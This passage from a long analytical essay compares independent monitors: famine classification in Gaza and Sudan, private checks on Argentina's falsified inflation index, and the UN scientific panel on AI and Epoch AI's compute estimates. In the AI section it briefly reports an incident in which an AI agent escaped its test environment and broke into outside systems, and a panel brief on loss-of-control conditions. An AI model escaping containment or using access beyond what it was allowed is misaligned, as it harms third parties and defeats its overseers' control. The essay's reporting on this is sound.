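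The committee's evidence on deaths was weaker. Israel calculated that a famine in Gaza City would have killed 100 to 200 people a day. By mid-August, Gaza's health ministry was reporting about six deaths a day from malnutrition across the whole territory, and 240 in total. The committee argued that the ministry missed people who died at home, and people who died of wounds or infections because they were starving. The ministry must have missed some of these deaths, but the committee had no direct measurement for those weeks and inferred that deaths had passed the threshold. Its phrase "with reasonable evidence" allows for this uncertainty, though few headlines included it.

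The Israel National News account of the exchange includes another fair criticism. The committee featured a July phone survey that found very severe hunger among 36% of households in Gaza City, but put another survey, which found 12%, in an annex. Israel also complained that the IPC had left it out of the analysis. The IPC answered that it excludes parties to a conflict to stay neutral.

After the October 2025 ceasefire more food entered Gaza, and by December no part of it was in famine (FAO, UNICEF, WFP and WHO (2025)). Critics noted that the IPC had repeatedly predicted worse conditions than occurred. The committee answered that warnings are supposed to prompt action, and that supplies into Gaza had generally increased after each one. This is a reasonable defence of a warning system, but it makes the forecasts hard to test, since a warning can be counted as a success whether or not famine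 follows.

### Losing FEWS NET through its only funder

In December 2024 FEWS NET warned that famine was unfolding in the far north of Gaza. Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, publicly called the warning inaccurate and its data outdated. FEWS NET had assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people were still there, but Lew argued that many of them had fled. USAID asked FEWS NET to retract the alert, and FEWS NET took it down within days.

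USAID said that it had raised similar doubts before publication, and before Lew spoke, but that FEWS NET published anyway (PBS). The doubts had substance, because a rate of two deaths per 10,000 people a day means 14 daily deaths among 70,000 people but only two among 10,000. But FEWS NET had stated that its conclusion held even if only 10,000 people remained. Nobody outside the US government could have forced the alert offline. FEWS NET had been free to publish without the IPC's consent in May, but that did not protect it from the agency that paid its staff.

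A month later the Trump administration froze foreign aid. Chemonics, the contractor that runs FEWS NET, received a stop-work order on 27 January 2025, and the website went offline two days later (Context). The freeze affected aid programmes of every kind, so FEWS NET was probably not singled out. Aid workers lost the forecasts and access to existing reports and data. The forecasts had been useful for much more than famine findings. In 2024, for example, they helped USAID choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains.

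Other organisations replaced only part of FEWS NET's work. The US Geological Survey, which had supplied it with environmental data, put up a site with limited information. The WFP continued to publish its own hunger map, and the IPC's working groups continued their classifications. But those groups meet periodically and often need a government's cooperation, while FEWS NET had produced regular forecasts for dozens of countries without depending on governments to cooperate.

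FEWS NET returned after about six months and promised to restore its full coverage (FEWS NET). It has not reported on Gaza since autumn 2025. By August 2026 it had also stopped publishing on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, where the administration had cut aid. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who heads Refugees International, told NPR that by reporting on these countries the administration would be "documenting the damage of their own decisions". The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. A lack of need can hardly explain the gap in Somalia, where about a third of the population faced acute food insecurity, but the other reasons might. After protests from former USAID staff, the Rockefeller Foundation and others, the department announced on 31 August that reporting on all three countries would resume in September.

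By late 2026, the IPC was working without Sudan's government, and FEWS NET was operating again, though the State Department could still narrow its coverage. On 2 December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the warning signs of famine were "flashing red" in Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan (allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026)).

### Disputing a finding or preventing one

The shared scale makes disagreements easier to resolve. The committee could point out deliveries that FEWS NET had missed, and Israel could argue against the IPC using its own manual and data. FEWS NET's finding on Zamzam could also go straight to the committee, because they used the same thresholds. No such scale connects the OECD's count of competing AI developers with Epoch's figures on who owns the chips.

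The drawback is that donors and reporters give far more attention to an area just past the famine threshold than to one just short of it, though almost as many people may be dying in the second. The committee warned in June 2024 that governments should not wait for a famine classification before acting. Governments accused of starving people also have a strong reason to dispute the classification.

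Governments have had little success fighting findings in public. Israel's objections did not get the August 2025 finding withdrawn, and Sudan's departure did not delay the next one. Missing data has blocked more findings. In Tigray, the IPC never got the evidence it needed to reach a verdict. In Sudan, the famine findings for Abu Shouk and Al Salam came almost five months after the one for Zamzam. In August 2025, the committee judged conditions in North Gaza, the governorate next to Gaza City, to be similar to those in the city or worse, but left it unclassified because it knew too little about the people there.

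Governments don't always cause these gaps on purpose. Fighting also keeps surveyors out, as in Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces besieged El Fasher and the camps around it. But a government that refuses permits can cite security, and it has no published finding to rebut. If the committee fills the gap by inference, as it did with deaths in Gaza, the government can attack the inference.

The committee has two partial remedies. It can describe conditions in an area it can't classify, as it did with North Gaza, though a description gets less attention than a famine finding. It can also use evidence gathered without anyone's permission, such as satellite images, market prices and phone surveys. FEWS NET is unusually good at collecting and interpreting this kind of evidence, so its dependence on one government is especially damaging.

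## Argentina's inflation figures: private estimates against a captured statistics office

In 2007 Argentina's government took over the national statistics institute, INDEC, whose figures it disliked. INDEC publishes the consumer price index, the official measure of inflation, which is used in wage talks, poverty statistics and payments on inflation-linked bonds. Because INDEC both collects the prices and publishes the index, the takeover gave the government control of both steps, whereas governments that disliked a famine finding had to challenge it from outside. Private economists, some provinces and a researcher in the United States kept measuring prices independently. They detected the false figures within a year, but INDEC did not publish a credible index again until 2016.

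### How the government took over the index

Annual inflation had passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls were not bringing it down. In January 2007 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of internal trade, demanded the list of shops where INDEC, the national statistics office, collects its prices. INDEC keeps the list confidential, partly because anyone who has it can put pressure on the shops. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, and the national director of statistics both refused, and the government removed them. The economy minister gave Bevacqua's job to one of her own former advisers, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*. INDEC's staff went on strike in March. Counts of how many had lost their jobs by the end of the year range from 13 to 19.

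Nobody outside INDEC has a full account of what its new managers did to the figures. In The Economist's *The price of cooking the books* (2012), Bevacqua recalls that Moreno wanted her to drop decimals instead of rounding them. This can roughly halve the annual rate, since prices that rise 1.9% a month rise 25.3% in a year, while 1% a month gives only 12.7%. INDEC also removed products from the basket when their prices jumped. Its head, Ana María Edwin, justified this by saying that poor people stop buying tomatoes when tomatoes become expensive, and hinted that her predecessors had inflated the index to benefit bondholders.

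Some changes were easy to spot at first. La Nación reported an early complaint about health insurance. Customers who wanted to keep their existing plan faced a 20% increase and those who accepted co-payments faced 2%, but INDEC counted only the 2%. In April 2008, INDEC stopped releasing the prices of individual goods, which made such changes much harder to catch. Berumen and Beker's *Argentina. An update on credibility in CPI and other Official Statistics* cites a 2012 study by INDEC's own staff union, which found that the index priced a kilo of beef at 11.92 pesos when shops charged 35.

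### Prices from supermarket websites

Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), carried out the most careful test of the official figures. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) examines whether prices on supermarket websites could reproduce official inflation in five Latican American countries. Between October 2007 and March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product for sale on the sites each day. The main Argentine source was the country's largest supermarket chain, which listed 781 varieties of milk alone.

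He calculated how much each product's price had changed since the previous day and took the geometric mean within each category. If one milk goes up 2% and another stays the same, the category rises by √(1.02 × 1.00) − 1, or about 1%. He then chained the daily changes into an index for each category and combined the categories using the weights from the official price index. He compared the result with only the parts of the official index that cover food, drink and household products. Since both indexes covered the same kinds of goods with the same weights, a large gap between them had to come from the prices they used.

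| Country | Online, average annual inflation (%) | Official, same categories (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 20.14 | 8.38 | +11.76 |
| Brazil | 4.72 | 5.91 | −1.19 |
| Chile | 3.00 | 3.19 | −0.19 |
| Colombia | 4.88 | 3.73 | +1.15 |
| Venezuela | 27.43 | 29.38 | −1.95 |

Outside Argentina, the largest gap was about two points, in Venezuela, where prices were rising even faster. Venezuela's online data had no categories, so that index is an unweighted average. The method is less reliable on timing. In Brazil and Venezuela, the online and official annual rates barely moved together, probably because one retailer can raise its prices earlier or later than the rest of the economy.

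The timing of changes in Argentina's official inflation rate closely matched Cavallo's data, but the level was wrong. He could closely reproduce the official series by taking a third of the inflation he observed. He infers that officials probably altered the totals at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people see, rather than thousands of individual prices. The union's beef figure suggests they altered some individual prices as well.

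He also tested other explanations for the gap. A second, online-only supermarket with richer customers showed much the same inflation as the first. So did the 597 products that had been under government price controls, because shops raised their prices quickly when each control ended. Online prices for the 45 foods in the official subsistence basket rose 91%, while INDEC reported a 31% rise. Finally, from each group of close substitutes, he picked the one product whose price had risen least over the whole period. Even with this selection, which was possible only in hindsight, annual inflation was still often twice the official rate.

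His data covered just under half of the official basket by weight, in one city, and left out rents and most services. He therefore showed only that INDEC's figures for supermarket goods were false. Inflation in the whole basket could have been lower, since subsidies held down some household bills. But Argentine consultancies, at least some of which counted services too, arrived at similar rates. Using his food prices raises the share of Argentines in poverty in early 2011 from the official 9.9% to 25.9%.

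### Fines for publishing a different number

The government could pressure the consultancies more easily than a researcher in Massachusetts. In February of 2011, a presidential election year, Moreno's office began sending them letters that challenged their methods. INDEC helped criticize those methods, according to a Reuters report in Stabroek News. One economist was told that he should have excluded domestic servants because their pay was "a wage, not a price". The consultancies faced fines of up to 500,000 pesos, about $120,000, under a law against misleading consumers that dated from the military dictatorship.

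Bevacqua, by then working for herself, was among the first fined, along with several firms that Stocker (2011) names. After a second round of fines in July, Euromoney counted eight fined consultancies. One of them, Orlando Ferreres, said it could not afford the fines but would keep publishing. A year later, Berumen and Beker found that no private consultant was still publishing estimates and some had stopped making them.

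INDEC defended the fines by arguing that incorrect private figures cause confusion and uncertainty. The American Statistical Association (2012) replied that a market economy always has both, especially when people have lost confidence in the official numbers, and that competing estimates help people judge the risks. INDEC's argument was weaker because it no longer released the prices that could prove the consultancies wrong.

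Eleven private organisations had offered independent estimates, but they all worked under the same law, so one official could silence them all. The official could not silence the provinces' own statistics offices in the same way, but the provinces relied on federal money. By the time of Cavallo's paper, seven provinces had announced that they would stop publishing.

### The IPC Congreso

In mid-2011, opposition members of the lower house of Congress began publishing an inflation figure on behalf of the consultancies. It became known as the IPC Congreso (IPC is the Spanish abbreviation for "consumer price index"). Each month the firms privately gave their estimates to the legislators, who averaged them and announced the result at a press conference without naming the firms. Argentina's constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for opinions they express in their work, so Moreno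 could not fine the legislators.

When private firms could no longer safely publish their own inflation estimates, legislators with legal immunity became a new hub and published the estimates for them. Secrecy gave the firms only part of their protection, because others in the profession knew their names. The legislators' immunity mattered more, because the government was punishing publication.

The IPC Congreso put inflation in 2011 at 22.8%, against INDEC's 9.5%. For 2012 the figures were 25.6% and 10.8%, according to La Nación's *Para el Indec, los precios crecieron 10,8% durante 2012*. People used the index despite its anonymity, even while the government was trying to punish those who produced it. The Montevideo news agency MercoPress reported in *Argentine congress October 'inflation index'* (2011) that it was common in labour contracts and in the courts.

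But outsiders could not check the average, because the legislators published it without the separate estimates, the baskets behind them or the contributors' names. The number of contributors also changed. MercoPress (2011) mentions half a dozen firms in September 2011, and MercoPress' *Non-official Argentine inflation hits 1.9% in December and 22.81% in 2011* (2012) reports nine by the following January. Such a change can move the average even if prices stay the same. If six firms estimate inflation at 22% and three new ones estimate it at 28%, the average rises to 24%. The legislators were also the government's opponents and gained from a high figure. There is no sign that they adjusted it, but sceptics had no way to verify this.

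Judging by sources outside the arrangement, a large distortion was unlikely. The province of Mendoza, which was still publishing inflation figures, reported 21.1% for the year to June 2011. PriceStats, an American company that calculates inflation from online prices, put it at 24.4% in early 2012. These figures could confirm that inflation was well above 20%, which was enough to discredit INDEC, but not whether it was 22% or 25%, a difference that matters a good deal in wage negotiations.

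### From detection to correction

The Economist stopped printing INDEC's inflation figures in February 2012. One of Argentina's best independent analysts had offered it data on condition that it hide the source and slightly disguise the numbers. The Economist declined because this might cause confusion, and chose figures from PriceStats, a company the Argentine government could not reach. It noted that peer-reviewed research supported the company's methods. PriceStats had grown out of Cavallo's project, according to his website Inflación Verdadera, so the company's figures and his study were not two independent checks on INDEC.

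The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had more formal authority, because its members must give it accurate data. Its board took up the Argentine figures in July 2011, when the IMF (2011) welcomed a promise to improve them. In September 2012 the IMF (2012) regretted the lack of progress. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina and set a deadline of 29 September. It had never censured a member before, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*, and the next steps could have led to Argentina losing its voting rights. Argentina did not make the required changes by the deadline.

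In February 2014 the government introduced a new index, which showed prices rising 3.7% in January, more than three times the official monthly rate a year earlier (Central Banking's *'Cornered' Argentina introduces new inflation index*). The improvement did not last, and for 2014 as a whole INDEC reported inflation of 23.9%, while the IPC Congreso showed 38%. Years later Cristina Kirchner, who had been president at the time, gave the figure as 38% in a speech, as La Voz noted.

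An election finally changed INDEC. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and appointed Jorge Todesca, whose consultancy Moreno had fined, to run it. Todesca called what he found "scorched earth", suspended the index and brought Bevacqua back as technical director. He recommended using the indices of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis, both of which had fed into the IPC Congreso (Notife's *IPC Congreso*). Because these indices had survived, they could stand in for the official one while INDEC rebuilt it. Bevacqua lost her post again in February 2016, LatinNews reported. INDEC resumed publication in June, and the IMF lifted its censure in November.

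Newspapers reported specific complaints about the index in early 2007. In January 2008, staff whom the government had forced out estimated 2007 inflation at 22%, not the official 8.5% (MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008)). A credible index returned more than eight years after that estimate and three years after the IMF's censure.

In the meantime, the private figures did influence nearly everyone except the people who could correct the official number. Unions used them in wage bargaining, and the government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012. Daniel and Lanata Briones (2019) argue in *Battles over numbers* that the loss of trust and the rival indices seriously weakened the government's ability to control inflation.

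### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau had cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. He said without evidence that the figures were rigged. Private data offered a partial check. ADP, a company that runs payrolls, publishes its own estimate of private-sector hiring, which had also been weak in those months. But the estimate leaves out government jobs, and ADP adjusts its sample using the bureau's fuller employment counts, so false official counts would eventually distort ADP's figures too. Payroll records also don't show how many people without a job are looking for one, which is needed to calculate the unemployment rate.

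INDEC's new dispute is over the spending weights in its price index, which still come from a 2004–05 survey. It had planned to switch to weights from a 2017–18 survey on 10 February 2026, but its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned eight days before. The government postponed the change, without setting a new date, until it had brought inflation down, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). Moreno had fined Lavagna in the earlier dispute, a penalty the Supreme Court later cancelled, and in 2018 Lavagna led the IPC Congreso team when it dropped its own average and adopted INDEC's figures (El Cronista).

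This time economists can estimate what the government is holding back, because INDEC has published the newer survey and still releases price changes by category. *Informe macroeconomico N 12*, from the Facultad de Ciencias Económicas at the University of Buenos Aires, calculates that the new weights would have raised the inflation figure for 2024 from 118% to 126%, because regulated prices such as utility bills and fares rose much faster than the rest. For 2025 they would have raised it only from 32% to 33%. Núñez (2026), in *Inflación*, used a basket updated for 2026 and put annual inflation as of October 2026 at 36.2%, compared with the official 33.4%.

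These gaps are far smaller than those of 2007–15. Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026) reports that the government defends the index as "robust". That defence is not absurd, since an old basket does not always understate inflation. But the decision to wait for a politically easier moment is still a form of control over what INDEC publishes. Recalculating the index with new weights can't reveal whether the underlying prices are correct. Checking them requires someone to collect prices independently, as Cavallo did until he ended his Argentine index in February 2018.

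## The UN scientific panel on AI and the monitors it relies on

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and it is the nearest thing AI has to a recognised hub. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Like the IPCC, the panel measures nothing itself. Its figures on who controls AI come from a handful of organisations, above all Epoch AI, so their reliability depends on how those organisations count models, chips and data centres.

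### From a newspaper article to a UN resolution

Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt made one of the best-known early cases for monitoring AI in October 2023, when they argued in the Financial Times that the world needed an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. They wanted independent experts to tell governments what AI systems could do and what was coming next. Both men had a financial stake in the industry. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was then running the AI company Inflection, and Schmidt, a former head of Google, had invested in AI firms.

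In August 2024 a group of experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative argued for two separate assessments. The UN would lead a broad one in which every country had a say, and independent scientists would write a narrower one on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The group doubted that any single process could produce global scientific agreement, because a body that includes every government is usually slow and political, and a small group of scientists can't claim to speak for everyone.

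The UN's members promised a panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. They set it up eleven months later with resolution 79/325.

An assessment of the most advanced AI systems already existed by then. Governments had commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published an interim version, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, in May 2024. The first full edition, renamed the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. About thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN appoint advisers to the report, but Bengio and his writers decide what goes in. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the organisations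 that have reviewed drafts.

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report had a section on market concentration. The 2026 edition dropped that section and focused on newer risks at the frontier, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That left the UN panel's assessment as the main international one that covers who controls AI.

The two bodies are less separate than the Carnegie group had in mind. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's report cites his Safety Report for several central points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two reports on these points is therefore not independent confirmation.

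### Forty members, and no government at the keyboard

The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The UN secretary-general proposed the members as a single list, drawn from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

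The American objection did not affect the panel's appointments, which were decided by vote. At the IPCC, where governments decide by consensus, it could have held them up for years. American hostility could still hurt the panel, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the panel has no power to make them disclose anything.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how the panel works. The panel produces an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

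So no delegation can strike a table it dislikes from the panel's report, as several did with an IPCC summary in Berlin in 2014. But diplomats also can't hold one another to the report, as they can with the IPCC's summaries.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies runs the panel's secretariat, with help from other UN bodies. Staff of the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the panel on content. The secretariat thanks four donors for money and in-kind support: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. None is an obvious party to the contest over AI, but there are only four, and the secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without them.

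The resolution excludes military AI, which outsiders know very little about, from the panel's scope. The panel can and does discuss mass surveillance by civilian agencies, but it largely cannot cover the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers and dependence on a few suppliers.

### A report in three months and a brief in eight weeks

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It wanted the report ready before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

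The panel produced its first brief even faster. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), a 28 July entry in a database of AI incidents, describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs. The panel released its assessment of the incident on 21 September, 55 days after the entry's date and somewhat longer after the break-in.

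In the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version" to release it while world leaders were in New York.

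The brief has little to do with who holds power, but its timing matters for monitoring concentrated power. When it appeared, the IPCC's members had been unable to agree on when to publish for more than two years. A hub that doesn't need government approval can respond to a merger or a large government contract while others still have time to react.

Speed also has drawbacks. The panel calls its text a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and three months left little time for the outside review that IPCC drafts go through. The UN panel's report contains some errors that reviewers typically catch, including one about its best-known figure on compute.

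### What the panel reports about concentration

Most of the evidence on concentration is in a section of about two pages, which draws on three sources. The panel takes market shares from the OECD and counts of models from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compendium of statistics. The national shares of compute come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which calculated them from public reports.

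| Subject | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | One firm has 80% or more of the market at several steps, including the most advanced chipmaking machines and the design of AI chips. The top three have over 60% in cloud services and in access to AI models | OECD |
| "Notable" AI models of 2025 | United States 59, China 35, elsewhere 13 | AI Index |
| Companies' share of those models | 91% | AI Index |
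| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters | United States 75%, China 15%, elsewhere 10% | Pilz and colleagues |

The panel concludes from this that many decisions about safeguards, access and release "sit inside private firms". It warns that concentration lets firms charge high prices and may lead to regulatory capture. It adds that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". These warnings are reasonable, but the panel does not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

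The figures in the table are all snapshots, so they can't show whether concentration is rising. The panel also doesn't give any company's share of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI publishes estimates. It therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between the 61% and two-thirds figures that other sources give for the biggest cloud companies.

The panel projects that the largest cloud and technology companies will invest $770 billion in 2026, whereas the OECD forecast $660 billion. The forecasts may cover different companies or date from different times, but the panel doesn't mention the OECD's figure. A chart beside the spending figures puts the annual revenue of leading AI companies at $73 billion, of which Anthropic and OpenAI account for $72 billion. The chart leaves out Google, which makes the market look more concentrated than it is.

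### Tracing the 75%

In the section on concentration, the panel describes the clusters behind the 75% figure as the 500 "largest-known". It calls them the world's top 500 in the executive summary. In a caption under the spending chart, it makes the broader claim that the United States hosts close to 75% of global AI compute capacity. Only the description in the section on concentration matches what Pilz and colleagues did.

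The researchers looked for clusters that companies and governments had disclosed. Their software ran Google searches for successive 12-day periods from 2019 to early 2025, and a language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages. People then checked the results and added systems from existing lists. The researchers included a cluster only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's best at the time. They compared their total with estimates of chip production and sales, and calculated that they had found 10–20% of the world's capacity.

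The 75% therefore describes a sample that covers at most a fifth of world capacity. If the sample covers 15%, the known American clusters make up about 11% of world capacity, and another 85% is missing from the data. The American share could then be anywhere between 11% and 96%. Narrowing that range requires assuming that the missing clusters are spread across countries much like the known ones.

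There are good reasons to doubt that the sample is representative. It includes 43% of the H100 chips Meta was reported to own, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It includes only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Chinese owners may also have grown more secretive to avoid American sanctions.

Suppose the researchers found 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese and 15% of everyone else's. Dividing each country's part of the sample by its coverage gives:

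- United States: 75 ÷ 0.20 = 375
- China: 15 ÷ 0.10 = 150
- elsewhere: 10 ÷ 0.15 = 67

The American share is then 375 out of 592, or 63%, and the Chinese share is 25%. If coverage is instead 10% for the United States and 20% for China, the shares become 84% and 8%. Both cases fit the overall coverage the researchers report.

Pilz and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing their Chinese total with an estimate by the market research firm IDC. They found that they had captured between 10% and 20% of China's capacity each year from 2020 to 2024, much like their coverage of the world, so they trust their country shares. The check is sensible but rough. Its 2024 figure of 20% would mean that they had found a larger fraction of China's capacity than of America's, and that China's true share was below 15%. The missing Chinese chips suggest that it was higher.

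A single machine could also change the result considerably. The largest in the sample, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had slightly more computing power than all the known Chinese clusters combined. If the search had missed one Chinese system of that size, adding it would cut the American share from 75% to about 65% and raise the Chinese share to about 27%.

The size of the American lead over China also depends on the unit. The known American clusters had about five times the computing power of the Chinese ones when measured in calculations with 16-bit numbers, and nearly eight times when measured in H100-equivalents, which give credit to chips that can work faster with less precise numbers.

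None of this changes the conclusion that the United States had far more AI compute than China in March 2025, when the data end. But "about three-quarters" is more precise than the evidence allows. The data were also sixteen months old when the panel published them, and the power of the leading machine had been doubling every nine months.

The figures also cover where machines are located rather than who controls them. Foreign companies own some of the clusters, and customers anywhere can rent time on many of them. Pilz and colleagues declined to compare companies with one another because their data covered them too unevenly. They found that companies' share of known capacity doubled from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell, and they consider that shift too large to be an artefact. The panel left this finding out, although it is one of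 the few good measurements of a change in who holds compute.

### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Two of the four researchers behind the 75% figure worked at Epoch AI, and a third split his time between it and another institute. Epoch AI keeps the data up to date and has since built a second database that starts from buildings. Its *Methodology* explains how it built the second database.

Staff learn of a site from the news, company announcements or their own earlier searches, and then look for it in satellite images. Modern AI data centres are hard to disguise as warehouses because they give off so much heat. Analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators lined up beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. A series of images also shows when the land was cleared and when the roofs went on.

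Permits fill some of the gaps. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators. Some applications include blueprints. Companies also disclose some information voluntarily, sometimes on social media.

From the size and number of the fans, analysts estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much electricity the computers use:

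computer power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. In other comparisons, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference value. It expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

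Mistakes about the type of equipment can be much worse. Analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Epoch AI describes the error on its website.

The best-documented site is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides computing for OpenAI. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power each building can draw, some from reported figures and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. If each chip needs about 3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 147-megawatt building holds 49,000 chips. The lowest estimate would give 46,000 and the highest 63,000. A company could mislead outsiders about its chip orders, but it would be much harder to make the fans, permits and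 substation match the false number.

Epoch AI usually has fewer sources than this. Where it doesn't know which chips are inside, it infers them from its estimates of what the owner was buying a few months earlier, so an error in one of its databases can carry over into another.

Epoch AI checks coverage in the same way, by comparing the sites it has found with its own estimate of all AI chips sold. On 3 December 2026 it put coverage at 46%, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 30% and 79%. Total capacity could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times what Epoch AI has located. This coverage is much better than 10–20%, but most of the sites are in the United States, partly because Epoch AI began there. Anyone who used this database to calculate national shares would repeat the problem with the 75% figure.

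Small sites are easy to miss in satellite images, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. More seriously, the images can't show who is using the computers, which is often the most important fact for a monitor of power. Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, so even a perfect count of the chips at a site may not reveal whether OpenAI, Anthropic or a thousand small customers rent them.

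### How independent the sources are

Epoch AI, METR and the AI Index account for only about a dozen of the 386 references in the panel's report, but they supply most of the numbers a reader is likely to remember. Three of the report's six figures use Epoch AI's data, and one of those also uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The other three are two explanatory diagrams and a map of languages.

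The sources for concentration overlap more than they appear to in the table. In past editions, the AI Index took its list of notable models from Epoch AI. If the 2026 edition did the same, three of the table's four rows trace back to Epoch AI, and only the OECD's market shares come from elsewhere. Epoch AI decides which models are "notable", and that choice affects both the count for each country and the 91% figure for companies.

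Most of Epoch AI's money has come from philanthropy, especially Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. It has supported many other groups that study AI risk, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, where one of the researchers behind the 75% figure worked. There is no evidence that Coefficient Giving has tried to shape anyone's figures. The danger, as with FEWS NET, is that a single funder's change of mind could weaken several monitors at once.

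Epoch AI has also taken money from a company it monitors. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI did not reveal this until 20 December, when OpenAI announced a record score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted it should have insisted on more openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

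The affair matters here because Epoch AI accepted terms that let a company decide when the public would learn of that company's role. The affair did not involve compute, and nobody has shown that it affected the FrontierMath scores. The panel uses those scores in its first chart, where the best score rises from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and names Epoch AI as the source.

Several panel members have ties to the industry too. Joëlle Barral has worked at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. The preliminary report lists members by country but omits their employers.

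The panel reports that an AI health assistant in an unnamed country made the right diagnosis 93% of the time, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. According to the trade magazine article it cites, the assistant belongs to the Russian group Sber. Andrei Neznamov, the panel's Russian member, has worked for Sber. He may have had nothing to do with the passage, and it concerns medicine rather than power. But readers who see neither the company's name nor the members' employers can't know to ask whether he was involved.

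### The case against the panel, and the replies

The UN panel can't steer AI, because it may not recommend policies and no government has to respond to its findings. This makes American officials' objection that the UN has no business steering AI the weakest criticism of the panel.

The objection to industry members is stronger. An employee of Google DeepMind can know which findings would be unwelcome at work without being told. The panel's defenders can answer that companies employ many of the people who understand frontier systems best, and that a few industry researchers among 40 members can't determine a conclusion on their own. That answer is persuasive for most subjects, but less so for concentration of power, where the panel must judge whether those members' employers have too much. It would be better if industry members didn't help draft the sections on this subject, or if the panel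 at least printed their employers beside their names.

Others will say that a panel which relies so much on Epoch AI puts the UN's name on one group's estimates. When the United Nations launched the report, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities in it "independently verified". The panel, at least, had not verified them, because its job is to synthesise existing research. Gill was well placed to know this, since his office coordinates the secretariat.

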